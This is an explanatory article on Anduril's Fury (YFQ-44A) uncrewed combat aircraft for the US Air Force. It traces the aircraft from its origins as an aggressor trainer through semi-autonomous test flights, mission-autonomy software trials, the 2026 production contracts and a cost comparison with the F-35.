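# Anduril Fury (YFQ-44A): an uncrewed combat aircraft for the US Air Force

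## Fury's origin and its selection by the Air Force, 2019 to April 2024

Fury is a jet-powered uncrewed fighter that the American defence company Anduril builds for the US Air Force. It is about half the size of an F-16 and has no cockpit. The Air Force intends it to fly beside crewed fighters and carry extra missiles for them. Blue Force Technologies, a small North Carolina company, originally designed it to simulate enemy aircraft in pilot training. Anduril bought the company in September 2023. In April 2024, the Air Force picked Fury and a rival design from General Atomics for the first round of its Collaborative Combat Aircraft program.

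### Why the Air Force wanted uncrewed fighters

Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) is the name of both the program and the aircraft in it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) describes the aircraft as large uncrewed jets that take direction from human pilots. Their possible missions include air combat, ground attack, jamming and reconnaissance.

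One reason the Air Force wants uncrewed combat aircraft is that its fleet has shrunk since the 1990s, partly because aircraft cost so much to develop, buy and operate. Meanwhile, China has developed long-range missiles and air defences that make it harder for American aircraft to control the air in a war. Enough additional aircraft might overwhelm those defences, but *Anduril and General Atomics to Develop New Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that the service could neither build enough crewed aircraft nor train enough pilots. Officials instead want what they call "affordable mass".

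The Air Force expected to pay about $30 million for each CCA, roughly a third of the price of an F-35, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). Frank Kendall, Secretary of the Air Force until January 2025, expected the next crewed fighter to cost "multiple hundreds of millions of dollars" apiece. Officials also hoped to save on upkeep. Operators can practise with CCAs in simulation, so the real aircraft would fly less and wear out more slowly.

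Planners arrived at a fleet of 1,000 CCAs by assigning two to each of 200 future fighters and 300 F-35s. This was a planning assumption, not a finding about how many a war would require, and Kendall spoke of as many as 2,000.

Lt. Gen. Richard Moore, then the Air Force's deputy chief of staff for plans and programs, said in April 2024 that the service would first concentrate on using these aircraft to add missiles to a formation, ahead of other possible missions. A stealth fighter can carry only a limited number of missiles because it has to keep them inside its body to stay hard to detect on radar. Wargames had also led planners to favour simpler aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in them, a sophisticated, very stealthy CCA proved less useful in a Pacific campaign than a larger number of plainer ones.

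The Air Force is buying CCAs in rounds called increments. Fury is part of Increment 1, in which the Air Force's priority is to field aircraft quickly. Increment 2 is a separate competition for later aircraft, probably with different capabilities.

### Semi-autonomous flight and mission autonomy

The best-known military drones are the Predator and the Reaper, which General Atomics has built since the 1990s. Both are remotely piloted by a crew on the ground, who fly the aircraft over a data link much as they would from a cockpit.

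When Fury first flew, Jason Levin, who runs engineering for Anduril's combat aircraft, said there was "no operator with a stick and throttle flying the aircraft behind the scenes". The War Zone's *Anduril's YFQ-44 Fury 'Fighter' Drone Has Flown (Updated)* reports that the aircraft follows a mission plan, moves its own controls and throttle, and comes back to land when someone presses a button. A person supervises throughout. Anduril and the Air Force call this semi-autonomous flight, and engineers describe the supervisor as "on the loop" instead of "in" it.

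Flight software keeps an aircraft stable and on course. Mission autonomy is a further layer of software that takes a tactical order, such as to patrol an area, and works out the manoeuvres, sensor use and cooperation with other aircraft needed to carry it out. The Air Force buys this layer separately from the airframe. DefenseScoop names Collins Aerospace and Shield AI as the suppliers for Increment 1, working through the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned interface standard that lets different companies' software run on different aircraft.

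Neither term indicates who decides to fire. An aircraft can fly a whole mission without a pilot and still need a person's order to release a weapon.

### From training opponent to combat aircraft

Blue Force Technologies specialised in carbon-fibre structures and rapid prototypes. In the late 2010s it proposed a fast, low-flying reconnaissance drone named Grackle. The fullest account of what followed is The War Zone's *The Rise Of Fury*, which draws on two and a half years of interviews with Blue Force and Anduril, so much of its detail comes from the companies. Air Force officers told Blue Force they had no requirement for Grackle. After the briefing, someone took the company's representatives aside and asked, "Have you looked at high-performance aircraft for adversary air purposes?"

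Adversary air, also known as "red air" or aggressor flying, means flying as the enemy in training. Blue Force estimated that the Air Force needed around 100,000 such flights a year. Contractors flew some of them in vintage fighters and business jets, which are poor stand-ins for a modern stealth fighter. An F-35 is much better, but it costs about $36,000 an hour to fly. Blue Force wanted its own aircraft to cost less than $5,000 an hour.

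It also wanted more training from each flight. By its account, a typical contractor jet gave 20 minutes of mock combat in a 1.2-hour flight. The new drone would carry enough fuel for two 40-minute sessions 150 nautical miles from base. These were sales claims for an aircraft that did not yet exist, but they show what the designers were trying to build.

Blue Force first called the aggressor aircraft REDmedium and then Fury. It had to look and behave like a Chinese J-20 to the pilots training against it. It therefore needed a controlled radar signature, the ability to turn hard, and room for interchangeable sensors and jammers, all of which are also useful in combat.

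The control scheme also anticipated the later combat role. One operator was to supervise four to eight aircraft from a single console and load each with pre-planned "plays". A simulation would check that the aircraft could physically fly the plan. The operator could then step in with preset commands, such as to start jamming or react to a missile shot.

The Air Force Research Laboratory dates its small-business contracts with Blue Force to 2019, when work began on requirements, design and a structural test article. In March 2022 the laboratory announced a 12-month contract, initially worth $9 million, under a program named Bandit. Blue Force was to develop the design to critical design review, test the engine on the ground and check how it fitted the airframe. The contract included options for up to four aircraft and their first flights. Blue Force had built an "iron bird", a welded steel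 rig with real actuators and computers, to test the systems together before building an aircraft.

Aviation Week's *Anduril Buys Advanced UAV Jet Designer Blue Force Technologies* reported that the Air Force abandoned Fury in 2023 after cancelling its requirement for an uncrewed aggressor, even though the design had passed its critical review. That would have left Fury needing a new purpose as well as a new owner. However, The War Zone still listed the aggressor project among the Air Force's current efforts in September 2023.

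At a 2022 trade show, Blue Force displayed artwork of a design related to Fury with air-to-air missiles under its wings. In January 2023 it said that Fury could be adapted for other missions. By then the Air Force was planning for 1,000 collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs).

Anduril announced the purchase on 7 September 2023 without disclosing the price. The company gained about 90 employees and two sites near Raleigh. Anduril, founded in 2017, was known for software and smaller drones, and had just launched Lattice for Mission Autonomy, its software for directing teams of uncrewed vehicles. Fury gave it a large, fast aircraft to run that software on. Chris Brose, Anduril's chief strategy officer, would not confirm a CCA bid to Aviation Week, but said the company was "all-in" on the need for aircraft of that kind. He also said customers could buy Fury with another firm's autonomy software,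 or Lattice for another firm's aircraft.

### The airframe

Fury is laid out like a small fighter, with swept wings, a conventional tail and an air intake under the fuselage. It takes off and lands on a runway. Its single turbofan comes from an engine family that powers many Cessna Citation business jets, so parts and maintenance are easy to find. At full weight, the engine's thrust would equal about four-fifths of the aircraft's weight, a ratio closer to a fighter's than a business jet's.

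Nearly all the detailed public figures come from Blue Force and describe the aggressor. An Anduril executive told The War Zone in September 2023 that the expected size and performance had not changed. In the table, "company" marks these figures, which were design targets, not test results.

| Feature | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Length | about 20 ft (6.1 m) | Company |
| Wingspan | about 17 ft (5.2 m) | Company |
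| Maximum take-off weight | about 5,000 lb (2,270 kg) | Company |
| Engine | one Williams FJ44-4M, 4,000 lb of thrust | Company |
| Top speed | about Mach 0.95, just below the speed of sound | Company; the Air Force lists CCA top speed as classified |
| Ceiling | 50,000 ft (15,200 m) | Company |
| Turning limits | +9 g and −3 g briefly; 4.5 g sustained at about 20,000 ft | Company |
| Internal payload | up to 400 lb (180 kg) of sensors or jammers | Company |
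| Combat radius | more than 700 nautical miles (1,300 km) | Official, for both Increment 1 designs |
| Price | about $30 million | Official projection for CCAs |

*Anduril FQ-44 Fury* (Parsch, 2025) gives the same length, wingspan, speed and ceiling for the prototype, but labels them as estimates and leaves weight and range blank. Its sources include The War Zone's article, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

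Combat radius is the distance an aircraft can fly out, carry out its mission and still get home. The official figure comes from a graphic that Gen. David Allvin, then the Air Force's chief of staff, published in May 2025. Aviation Today (2025) compared it with 590 nautical miles for the F-22 and 670 for the F-35A. With the official radius, a CCA would be able to keep up with either fighter without refuelling sooner. Neither CCA had flown when the graphic was published, so this too was a planned figure.

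Fury's degree of stealth is less clear. Military Times (2025) took the same graphic to mean stealth comparable to the F-35's, while Defense One (2025) wrote only of "some stealth attributes". Fury carries its missiles externally, on two stations that can each hold an AIM-120, the standard American radar-guided air-to-air missile. External missiles reflect radar, which is why the F-35 carries its own internally when it needs to stay undetected. Fury's radar signature will therefore be larger when it is armed.

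The expected price also rose. In 2022 Blue Force gave a price range of $2 million to $20 million for the aggressor, probably towards the lower end. The Air Force projected a price well above that range for a CCA.

### The April 2024 selection

Five companies had design contracts for Increment 1. On 24 April 2024 the Air Force dropped Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, three of the largest defence contractors in the country, and kept Anduril and General Atomics. The Air Force said in *Air Force exercises two Collaborative Combat Aircraft option awards* that it would fund the two for "detailed designs, manufacture, and testing of production representative test articles". These are prototypes similar enough to the final product that testing them helps the buyer evaluate it. The announcement did not say how much either company would receive. For the whole CCA program, the Air Force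 had requested $577.1 million for fiscal year 2025 and planned to spend $8.9 billion through 2029.

The Air Force had not yet ordered a fleet and planned to decide on production in fiscal year 2026. The three losing companies could still compete for production work if they paid for their own development, and they could also enter Increment 2.

Kendall had hoped to keep three companies in the program. Air & Space Forces Magazine inferred that either the budget could not support a third or the companies were unwilling to share more of the cost. The Air Force did not say publicly why it preferred the two designs it chose, and little is publicly known about the losing bids. Boeing told Breaking Defense (*Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics for next round of CCA work*, 2024) that it had offered a proprietary design rather than its MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which was already flying in Australia. Lockheed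 and Northrop had not confirmed what they entered. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Fury won on performance, price or the promise of quick production.

General Atomics, the other winner, based its entry (later designated the YFQ-42A) on the XQ-67A, an experimental sensor-carrying drone it had built for the Air Force Research Laboratory. The Congressional Research Service notes that the XQ-67A emphasised endurance over speed and manoeuvrability. Fury, by contrast, was originally designed to imitate an enemy fighter.

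General Atomics also had a head start, since its XQ-67A had made two test flights by the time of the decision and no Fury had flown. The company had decades of experience with large drones, while Anduril had owned the Fury design for less than eight months. The designs' different origins indicate what each team valued, but neither they nor the head start shows how the finished aircraft compare. The Air Force has published a single combat radius for both and kept their top speed secret.

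### Designations and names

The Air Force gave the two aircraft their designations in March 2025. In YFQ-44A, Y stands for prototype, F for fighter and Q for uncrewed aircraft; 44 is the design number and A marks the first version. The Air Force drops the Y when an aircraft enters production, so the production Fury is the FQ-44A. Allvin said that the service had never before given uncrewed aircraft a fighter designation, but that this "may be just symbolic". Nobody has explained why the design number is 44. Parsch points out that it is out of sequence for both fighters and drones, and does not directly follow its rival's 42.

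"Fury" was only a company name for the aircraft until 14 September 2026, when Secretary of the Air Force Troy Meink made it official at a conference in Maryland. General Atomics had called its aircraft Dark Merlin. D'Urso (2026) reported in *U.S. Air Force Names CCAs as FQ-42 "Vengeance" and FQ-44 "Fury"* that the Air Force replaced that name with Vengeance.

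## Prototype flights and autonomy software, May 2025 to April 2026

Ground testing of both Increment 1 aircraft began in May 2025, and FlightGlobal reported that Anduril started first. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing*, the plan was for the manufacturers to run their own tests, for evaluators at Edwards Air Force Base in California to test each design independently, and for a new Experimental Operations Unit to work out how to use the aircraft in service. The Air Force has released no detailed test results, and almost everything public about Fury's early flights comes from the companies involved or from short Air Force statements.

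### Why Fury flew second

The Air Force expected both prototypes to fly in the summer of 2025, but only General Atomics' YFQ-42A did. In September, Anduril executives blamed software for Fury's delay. Defense One's *Anduril blames CCA delay on push for ‘semi-autonomous’ first flight* (2025) reported that they wanted Fury to take off, fly and land semi-autonomously on its first flight. Anduril had no ground control station from which a pilot could fly Fury remotely. Its engineering head, Jason Levin, said developing one "would have been a step backwards".

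The software for taxiing, take-off and landing therefore had to work before Fury could fly. Diem Salmon, an Anduril vice president, said that solving the hard part first would let the company "leapfrog" parts of the test plan. The Air Force had not demanded this approach. Levin said the service had "very few hard requirements" for the program, according to *Anduril’s Fury Will Take Off For The First Time* (The War Zone (TWZ), 2025).

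The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) also reported that a mechanical fault damaged Fury's engine in August, before a planned test flight, according to a summary in The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. The executives' explanation in September, as Defense One and TWZ reported it, did not include the engine damage. It is unclear how much of the delay each problem caused.

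### The first flight, from taxi to landing

Fury first flew on 31 October 2025 from Southern California Logistics Airport, a former Air Force base in Victorville where Anduril tests the aircraft. Two L-29 training jets flew alongside as chase planes.

People had decided the route beforehand. Salmon had described a "pre-planned" flight profile that onboard software would carry out. Engineers developed that software in simulation, then ran it on the real electronics and on the "iron bird" test rig. Levin said there was always a mismatch when the software moved to real hardware, so the team had to fix it and retest.

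Before its first flight, Fury had already taxied to a series of designated points and back after an operator pressed a button. Defense Daily reported that the plan was for Fury to operate semi-autonomously throughout the first flight, from taxiing out to taxiing back.

On the first flight, an operator pressed a button to launch the aircraft and then supervised. The aircraft followed its flight path and landed on its own, according to an Anduril spokesperson cited in *Anduril's YFQ-44A CCA makes first flight* (Cushman, 2025).

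The supervisor had no stick to correct a bad turn or a poor landing approach. A supervisor can send the aircraft an order, such as to return and land. Anduril told CBS News that Fury also has a "kill switch", a button that aborts the mission.

Anduril's descriptions of the landing differ slightly. In its statement on the day, the company said Fury returned "at the push of a button". According to Aerospace America's *Anduril Industries Talks Autonomy, Fury’s History-Making Flight and What Comes Next*, Levin told a conference in January 2026 that a single press had covered the take-off, the mission and the landing. Both could be true if the return button only calls the aircraft home early.

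TWZ pointed out that the Reaper and the Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone, could already take off and land automatically to varying degrees. Anduril made the narrower claim that no new design had previously done all this on its first flight. Levin said he did not know of another aircraft that had.

Neither Anduril nor the Air Force said how long Fury flew or what it did in the air. When a reporter asked whether the flight had gone as planned, Levin replied, "I don't think I can say any specifics." He said the team still had to prove the aircraft's speed, manoeuvrability, stealth and weapons integration. No measured figures for these have appeared since. Neither organisation has published how often supervisors have had to step in, which would be better evidence of how well the autonomy works than any single successful flight.

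### How the YFQ-42A's first flight differed

General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, operated from a ground station. The company called its approach "crawl, walk, run", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril’s CCA Makes First Flight; YFQ-44A Flies Semi-Autonomously*, and wanted to avoid unnecessary risk and start collecting data as early as possible. Its spokesman, C. Mark Brinkley, likened Anduril's approach to expecting a baby to go "straight from the crib to the Air Force marathon".

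General Atomics had also designed the YFQ-42A for semi-autonomous flight, and had spent five years developing the flight software on another of its jets, the MQ-20 Avenger. The difference between the two first flights therefore reflects test method more than what the aircraft could eventually do.

By the end of February 2026, Anduril's method had not yet put Fury ahead of General Atomics' YFQ-42A, but Fury had caught up considerably. The YFQ-42A had already made push-button take-offs and landings. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026) describes how the aircraft also flew for more than four hours in early February under mission autonomy software from Collins Aerospace. Fury had started flying about two months after its rival and reached the same stage on 26 February, two to four weeks behind it. Some of the timing also depended on when the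 outside software suppliers were ready.

### "Clean-sheet design" to flight in 556 days

In its statement on the first flight, quoted at length in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Anduril Completes First Semi-Autonomous Flight of CCA Prototype*, Anduril said that Fury had gone from "clean-sheet design to wheels-up in just 556 days", which it called "faster than any major fighter aircraft program in recent history". *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Begins Flight Testing for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, a page from the investment firm DFJ Growth, defines "clean-sheet" as "no reuse of existing airframe, product, or codebase".

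The 556-day figure is about right, but it applies to a different period. There are 555 days from the selection on 24 April 2024 to 31 October 2025, or 556 counting both the first and last days. In a later release, reprinted in Joint Forces' *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software* (2026), Anduril also counts the 556 days from the April 2024 selection.

The design was not a clean sheet on that date, because Blue Force had been working on it under Air Force contracts since 2019 and had tested its propulsion system on a ground rig in January 2023. Levin said in January 2026 that Anduril had only "the idea of an airplane" until it met Blue Force, which had an outline of one.

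Levin said that the aircraft went through its preliminary design review, a formal check before detailed design, in 2024 and entered ground testing a year later. This timing suggests that Anduril still had to redesign the aircraft substantially for its new role. Levin also described the flight software as clean-sheet, but added that the team could draw on other Anduril products "flying similar software". Both the airframe and the code therefore appear to have reused some earlier work.

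The figure of 556 days is a fair measure of the time from a prototype contract to a first flight when starting from an existing design. That is still fast, but General Atomics was faster from the same starting date. The Air Force announced the YFQ-42A's first flight on 27 August 2025, 490 days after the selection, and gave the interval as 16 months in TWZ's *YFQ-42 ‘Fighter Drone’ Collaborative Combat Aircraft Has Flown For The First Time* (2025). General Atomics also started from an earlier design. Anduril's claim to the record therefore depends on treating Fury as a new design, or on not counting the YFQ-42A as a major fighter program.

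### The software in layers

Fury's first flight followed a preplanned route. In service, its mission autonomy software will also have to deal with changes. If a new no-fly zone lies across the aircraft's route, for example, the mission autonomy software plans a way around it, and the flight software then moves the controls and throttle to follow the new path. A-GRA is the interface between the two kinds of software.

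| Layer | Job | YFQ-44A (Fury) | YFQ-42A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission autonomy | Turns orders into routes, manoeuvres and teamwork | Shield AI's Hivemind; Anduril's Lattice | Collins Aerospace's Sidekick |
| A-GRA | Connects mission software to the aircraft | Government standard | Same standard |
| Flight autonomy | Taxis, takes off, holds a flight path and lands | Anduril | General Atomics |

The standard is meant to prevent "vendor lock", in which a customer must keep buying from one company because nobody else's software works on that company's product. If the standard works, the Air Force could replace a poor mission program without replacing the aircraft. Col. Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the service's fighter purchases, said in the U.S. Air Force's *Edwards mission benefits from Air Force move to CCA open architecture* (2026) that the best algorithms could then go onto "any A-GRA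 compliant platform".

That statement, dated 12 February 2026, also said that Collins and Shield AI had both started semi-autonomous flight testing with their aircraft partners. This seems to have been premature for Shield AI, which said the next day that it expected to begin flight tests on Fury "in the coming months", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026). Those tests began two weeks later.

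### Hivemind and Lattice on one flight

On 26 February 2026 Anduril and Shield AI announced that Fury had used both companies' mission autonomy software on a single flight over the Mojave Desert. The aircraft took off and flew itself to a designated point, where Shield AI's Hivemind took over and worked through a series of test cards, which list the tasks and conditions to check on a flight. Anduril then switched the aircraft to its own Lattice software, which repeated the test points, and Fury returned to land.

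Only the mission software changed. Engineers had connected Hivemind to Fury's existing flight control software, so the same aircraft could carry out commands from either mission program.

Public descriptions of the tasks give little detail. Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) says that Hivemind met every test point, including "handling mid-mission updates and initial operational behaviors". The first phrase suggests that the software accepted changes to its mission in flight, which a fixed flight plan would not allow. The second is too vague to identify specific tasks. Anduril said the test points represented future missions and that the software "performed as expected".

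The flight is good evidence that mission software from different companies can run on Fury. The integration still took engineers from Anduril and Shield AI several months, during which they tested the combined system in simulation and then with real hardware. Anduril said early adoption of A-GRA made the process quick, but did not estimate how long it would have taken otherwise.

General Atomics says its MQ-20 Avenger had already switched between Hivemind and the company's own software during a flight in 2025. Hivemind had also flown a Navy target drone and an Airbus helicopter, which is further evidence that it can move between very different aircraft. The Air Force wants to go further and have any compliant program run on any compliant CCA. In February 2026, each of the two Increment 1 types was still flying with its assigned supplier's software, and Anduril's aircraft was also flying with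 Lattice.

These tests did not measure how well either program fights. The companies described no opponent, no second aircraft working with Fury and no weapon release. Anduril said the next phase of testing would cover detailed mission concepts, weapons integration, flights with several CCAs and work with crewed fighters. Hivemind came closer to combat in June 2025, when it achieved a simulated air-to-air kill while flying a different aircraft, the MQ-20, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026).

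Hivemind and Lattice flew the same test points, so the flight could have produced a useful comparison of the two, but neither company published scores, timings or errors. Anduril also had a commercial interest in the result because it had used its own money to develop Lattice for the program.

### Airmen take over at Edwards

Anduril's staff led Fury's flight operations until April 2026, when they handed the aircraft to the Experimental Operations Unit, the Air Force group responsible for writing the first tactics and procedures for CCAs. The unit had operated as a small detachment since 2023 and became the equivalent of a full squadron in June 2025, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44 CCA Begins Testing with U.S. Air Force Experimental Operations Unit* (2026).

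The exercise took place between 5 and 12 April. Fury flew from Anduril's test site to Edwards, where the airmen flew it daily from a simulated forward base. They did the preflight and postflight checks, loaded and unloaded weapons, and commanded the aircraft on the ground and in the air. Air Force photographs show it carrying inert AIM-120 missiles. The 412th Test Wing, which does most of the service's flight testing, collected the data.

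Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, the unit's commander, said in the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that every sortie was carried out by "a warfighter, not an engineer or test pilot". Anduril still had some role, as one Air Force photo caption describes its technicians and airmen doing maintenance together.

Fury's operators used a rugged laptop, part of Anduril's Menace-T command system, to load the mission plan, start the taxi and take-off, send new orders during the flight and collect data afterwards. Anduril said the equipment amounted to "two Pelican cases and a laptop" (Pelican is a brand of tough carrying case).

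The Air Force expects an enemy such as China to attack its large bases, so it plans to spread aircraft across many smaller airfields, a concept it calls Agile Combat Employment. An aircraft that needs a permanent control station and a large ground crew would be hard to move between those airfields. Anduril said "a handful" of maintainers with a few days of training kept Fury flying, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*.

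That is encouraging for deployment, although the staffing claim comes only from Anduril. The Air Force said only that the flights had refined its procedures for deploying and sustaining CCAs, without specifying the changes. TWZ's *YFQ-44 Fury Fighter Drone Wraps Contested Operations Test* asked how many sorties Fury had flown. The official announcement did not give that number, the time needed to prepare the aircraft between flights, or the number of faults. About a week of flying is too short to show how the aircraft would hold up over months away from its manufacturer.

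The Air Force described the procedures as suitable for a "contested environment", meaning one where an enemy tries to interfere. Neither its account nor Anduril's mentions jamming of the link between the laptop and the aircraft, or a mock attack on the base. The two cases held only the control equipment, so a real forward base would still need fuel, missiles and the means to load them.

Helfrich defended giving airmen an unfinished aircraft so early, saying that an "85% solution" available today was far better than a perfect one that never arrived. The YFQ-42A, which had recently had an accident on take-off, did not fly in the exercise, so the exercise did not allow a direct comparison of the two aircraft.

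## The production order and the dispute over its value, March to September 2026

Anduril began building Fury in quantity while the Air Force was still deciding whether to buy it, General Atomics' YFQ-42A or both. In March 2026 the company announced that production had started at Arsenal-1, its new factory near Columbus, Ohio. The announcement did not commit the government to buying any aircraft beyond the prototypes.

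### From the factory floor to a goal of 500 aircraft

Reporters who toured Arsenal-1 that month saw a largely empty building with 22 workstations and no robots, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril’s New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* (2026). About 30 workers build the structure at the first four stations, then add hydraulics, fuel lines and electronics, and later the landing gear, wings and engine. Anduril said 94% of Fury's components were commercially available.

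Anduril initially aimed to build 50 aircraft a year, rising to 150 once it had hired enough people for extra shifts. By June it said the line could deliver up to 150 a year "in its current configuration", according to its statement in COTS Journal's *Anduril Wins Production Contract for U.S. Air Force CCA Program* (2026). Both statements could be true if the second refers to the equipment and not the workforce. Anduril would not tell reporters how many aircraft it had built, so outsiders cannot check either figure.

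In early April the Air Force asked Congress for $996.5 million to buy CCAs in fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027* reported that the Air Force also requested $150 million towards purchases in 2028 and $1.37 billion for further development. The budget documents did not give the number of aircraft, but Travis Sharp of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, estimated about 30 in DefenseScoop's *Air Force wants almost $1B to buy first CCA drones in 2027* (2026).

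On 17 June the Air Force announced contracts for both designs, four months ahead of schedule. They cover the last stage of development and the first three production lots, or batches. The Air Force kept the price, the size of each lot and the split between the two makers secret, and no public document commits the government to a particular number of aircraft. Col. Timothy Helfrich said the first lot could go ahead "as soon as we have funding appropriated", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen* (2026).

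The Air Force plans to buy more than 150 CCAs from both makers combined by the end of the decade. Its long-term goal is about 1,000, including later designs, according to its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Both numbers depend on future budgets.

The first Ohio-built Fury left the production line on 27 July, four months after work began there (Stassis, 2026, *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program*). This proved that the factory could complete an aircraft, but not that it could build 50 or 150 a year. The rollout did not add to what the government had agreed to buy.

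On 14 September, Secretary of the Air Force Troy Meink announced a goal of having at least 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032 (Stassis, 2026, *Vengeance and Fury*). *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026) described this as an increase on recent plans and noted that the service also wanted 500 new drones to succeed the Reaper. At $30 million each, 500 CCAs would cost $15 billion, about 15 times the purchase money requested for 2027. Meink did not order any aircraft, but manufacturers have begun to prepare for the larger fleet. In October, General Atomics brought in Spirit Defense, a Boeing subsidiary, to help it build more aircraft (Trevithick, 2026, *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone Production Ramp Up To Be Boosted*).

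### Why the Air Force bought both designs

Helfrich said the June decision followed a new competition and did not extend the 2024 contracts. The Air Force again invited bids from Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, but chose Anduril and General Atomics, as it had in 2024. By then those two had received two years of government money to build and test their aircraft, which the other three would have had to match with their own funds. *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, had predicted after the 2024 awards that those awards would probably settle the design for Increment 1.

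Helfrich said the Air Force judged the bidders on schedule, cost and performance, including whether they could help it reach 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. Buying both types gives the service two production lines and lets it shift orders between the companies in later lots, which gives each a reason to deliver on time and keep its price down. Trevithick (2026), in *USAF Orders Both General Atomics’ FQ-42 And Anduril’s FQ-44 Into Production*, argued that the split purchase lowers the risk in "what is still a high-risk program" and gives the Air Force two aircraft with different strengths.

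One of those risks had already led to an accident two months earlier, when a YFQ-42A crashed on 6 April shortly after takeoff from a company-owned airport near Palmdale, California. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. A safety review found that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to The Aviationist (2026). An autopilot needs accurate values for both to judge how far to move the controls.

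General Atomics corrected the software and resumed flying in May, after a pause that Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* put at roughly six weeks. The program did not halt, because Fury was flying with airmen at Edwards in the week of the crash. Helfrich said the crash played no part in the June decision. A similar fault could ground every CCA if the Air Force had only one type in service, but operating two types will require two sets of spare parts and two kinds of maintenance training.

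### The separate contest for software

The Air Force ordered the aircraft before choosing their mission autonomy software, an approach it calls "software sold separately". Six companies now have contracts that let them compete to supply software over six years: Anduril, Collins Aerospace, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Shield AI. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI also received money to develop their software for Increment 1.

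Those three are competing in two six-month phases. During the first, which should end in mid-December 2026, each company tries to bring its software as close as possible to the Air Force's standard for initial operational use. The Air Force will then keep one or two companies for the second phase and plans to choose a primary supplier by summer 2027. It can still buy licences from any of the six companies if the winner's software falls short.

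The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if the software gives operators a combat capability that matches their needs and feedback. A company could therefore meet every technical requirement and still lose part of its fee if airmen find the product hard to use. The announcement did not specify how much of the fee is at risk or how the Air Force will measure feedback.

Anduril is the only one of the two aircraft makers that also won funding to develop software for Increment 1. If its software is chosen, General Atomics' aircraft will probably use it too; otherwise Fury will probably use a competitor's. Breaking Defense reported that Anduril admitted its first approach had "basic problems" and that it had carried out "a complete rebuild". The winner may also find customers beyond the Air Force. Helfrich said the Navy, the Marine Corps and Special Operations Command had agreed to share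 a common baseline for autonomy, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* (2026).

### Comparing the cost of a CCA and an F-35

The exact price of Fury is classified. The latest public figure is an upper limit of about $30 million, from June, when Helfrich said the Air Force was meeting or beating its target of one-third of the price of an F-35. In March he had said "we are doing much better than that".

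The target depends on which F-35 price is used. Breaking Defense used $82.5 million for an F-35A, which gives a target of $27.5 million for a CCA. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Officials Say They’re Beating Cost Goal for CCA Drones* used an average of $101 million for recent F-35s, including engines, which gives about $34 million.

If a CCA costs $30 million and an F-35 costs $101 million, one F-35 costs as much as 3.4 CCAs. Support costs could make this ratio much larger or smaller. If an F-35 flies 200 hours a year for 20 years at $36,000 an hour, flying it adds $144 million to its cost. No hourly cost for a CCA is public, so the table uses two assumptions.

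| What the cost includes | F-35 | CCA | CCAs for the cost of one F-35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase only | $101 million | $30 million | 3.4 |
| Purchase and 20 years of flying; the CCA flies 50 hours a year at $10,000 an hour | $245 million | $40 million | 6.1 |
| Purchase and 20 years of flying; the CCA flies 200 hours a year at $18,000 an hour | $245 million | $102 million | 2.4 |

The Air Force expects something closer to the second row because it plans to train operators largely in simulation. It has not yet run a CCA fleet long enough to know whether this is right.

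Combat losses matter just as much. If an enemy shot down two F-35s in every 100 flights, replacing them would cost $202 million, which would also replace between six and seven CCAs. If CCAs were shot down more than 3.4 times as often as F-35s, each CCA flight would cost more in lost aircraft than an F-35 flight. This calculation leaves out the danger to the F-35's pilot, which is one of the main reasons for using a CCA. It also assumes that the two flights are equally useful, although an F-35 can do more.

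Heavy losses would also shrink the fleet quickly. If one CCA in ten failed to return from each mission, a fleet of 150 would fall to about 72 after seven missions. Anduril's factory would need about six months to replace the 78 lost aircraft, even at its claimed maximum of 150 a year.

### The military case

The main argument for CCAs is that the United States cannot build enough crewed fighters for a war with China. The Air Force asked for 62 new crewed fighters (38 F-35s and 24 F-15EXs) in its 2027 budget. Thirty CCAs would increase that year's purchase of combat aircraft by nearly half. If all 30 were Furies, together they could carry 60 air-to-air missiles.

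CCAs could also take on some of the danger pilots now face. Military Times' *From prototypes to production* (2026) describes them as "affordable enough to lose, capable enough to fight and numerous enough to matter". A commander could send one ahead of a crewed fighter, towards enemy aircraft or air defences. According to the Congressional Research Service, Gen. Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, has argued that CCAs could also confuse enemy aircraft. An opponent would have more targets to track and would have to decide which were worth a missile.

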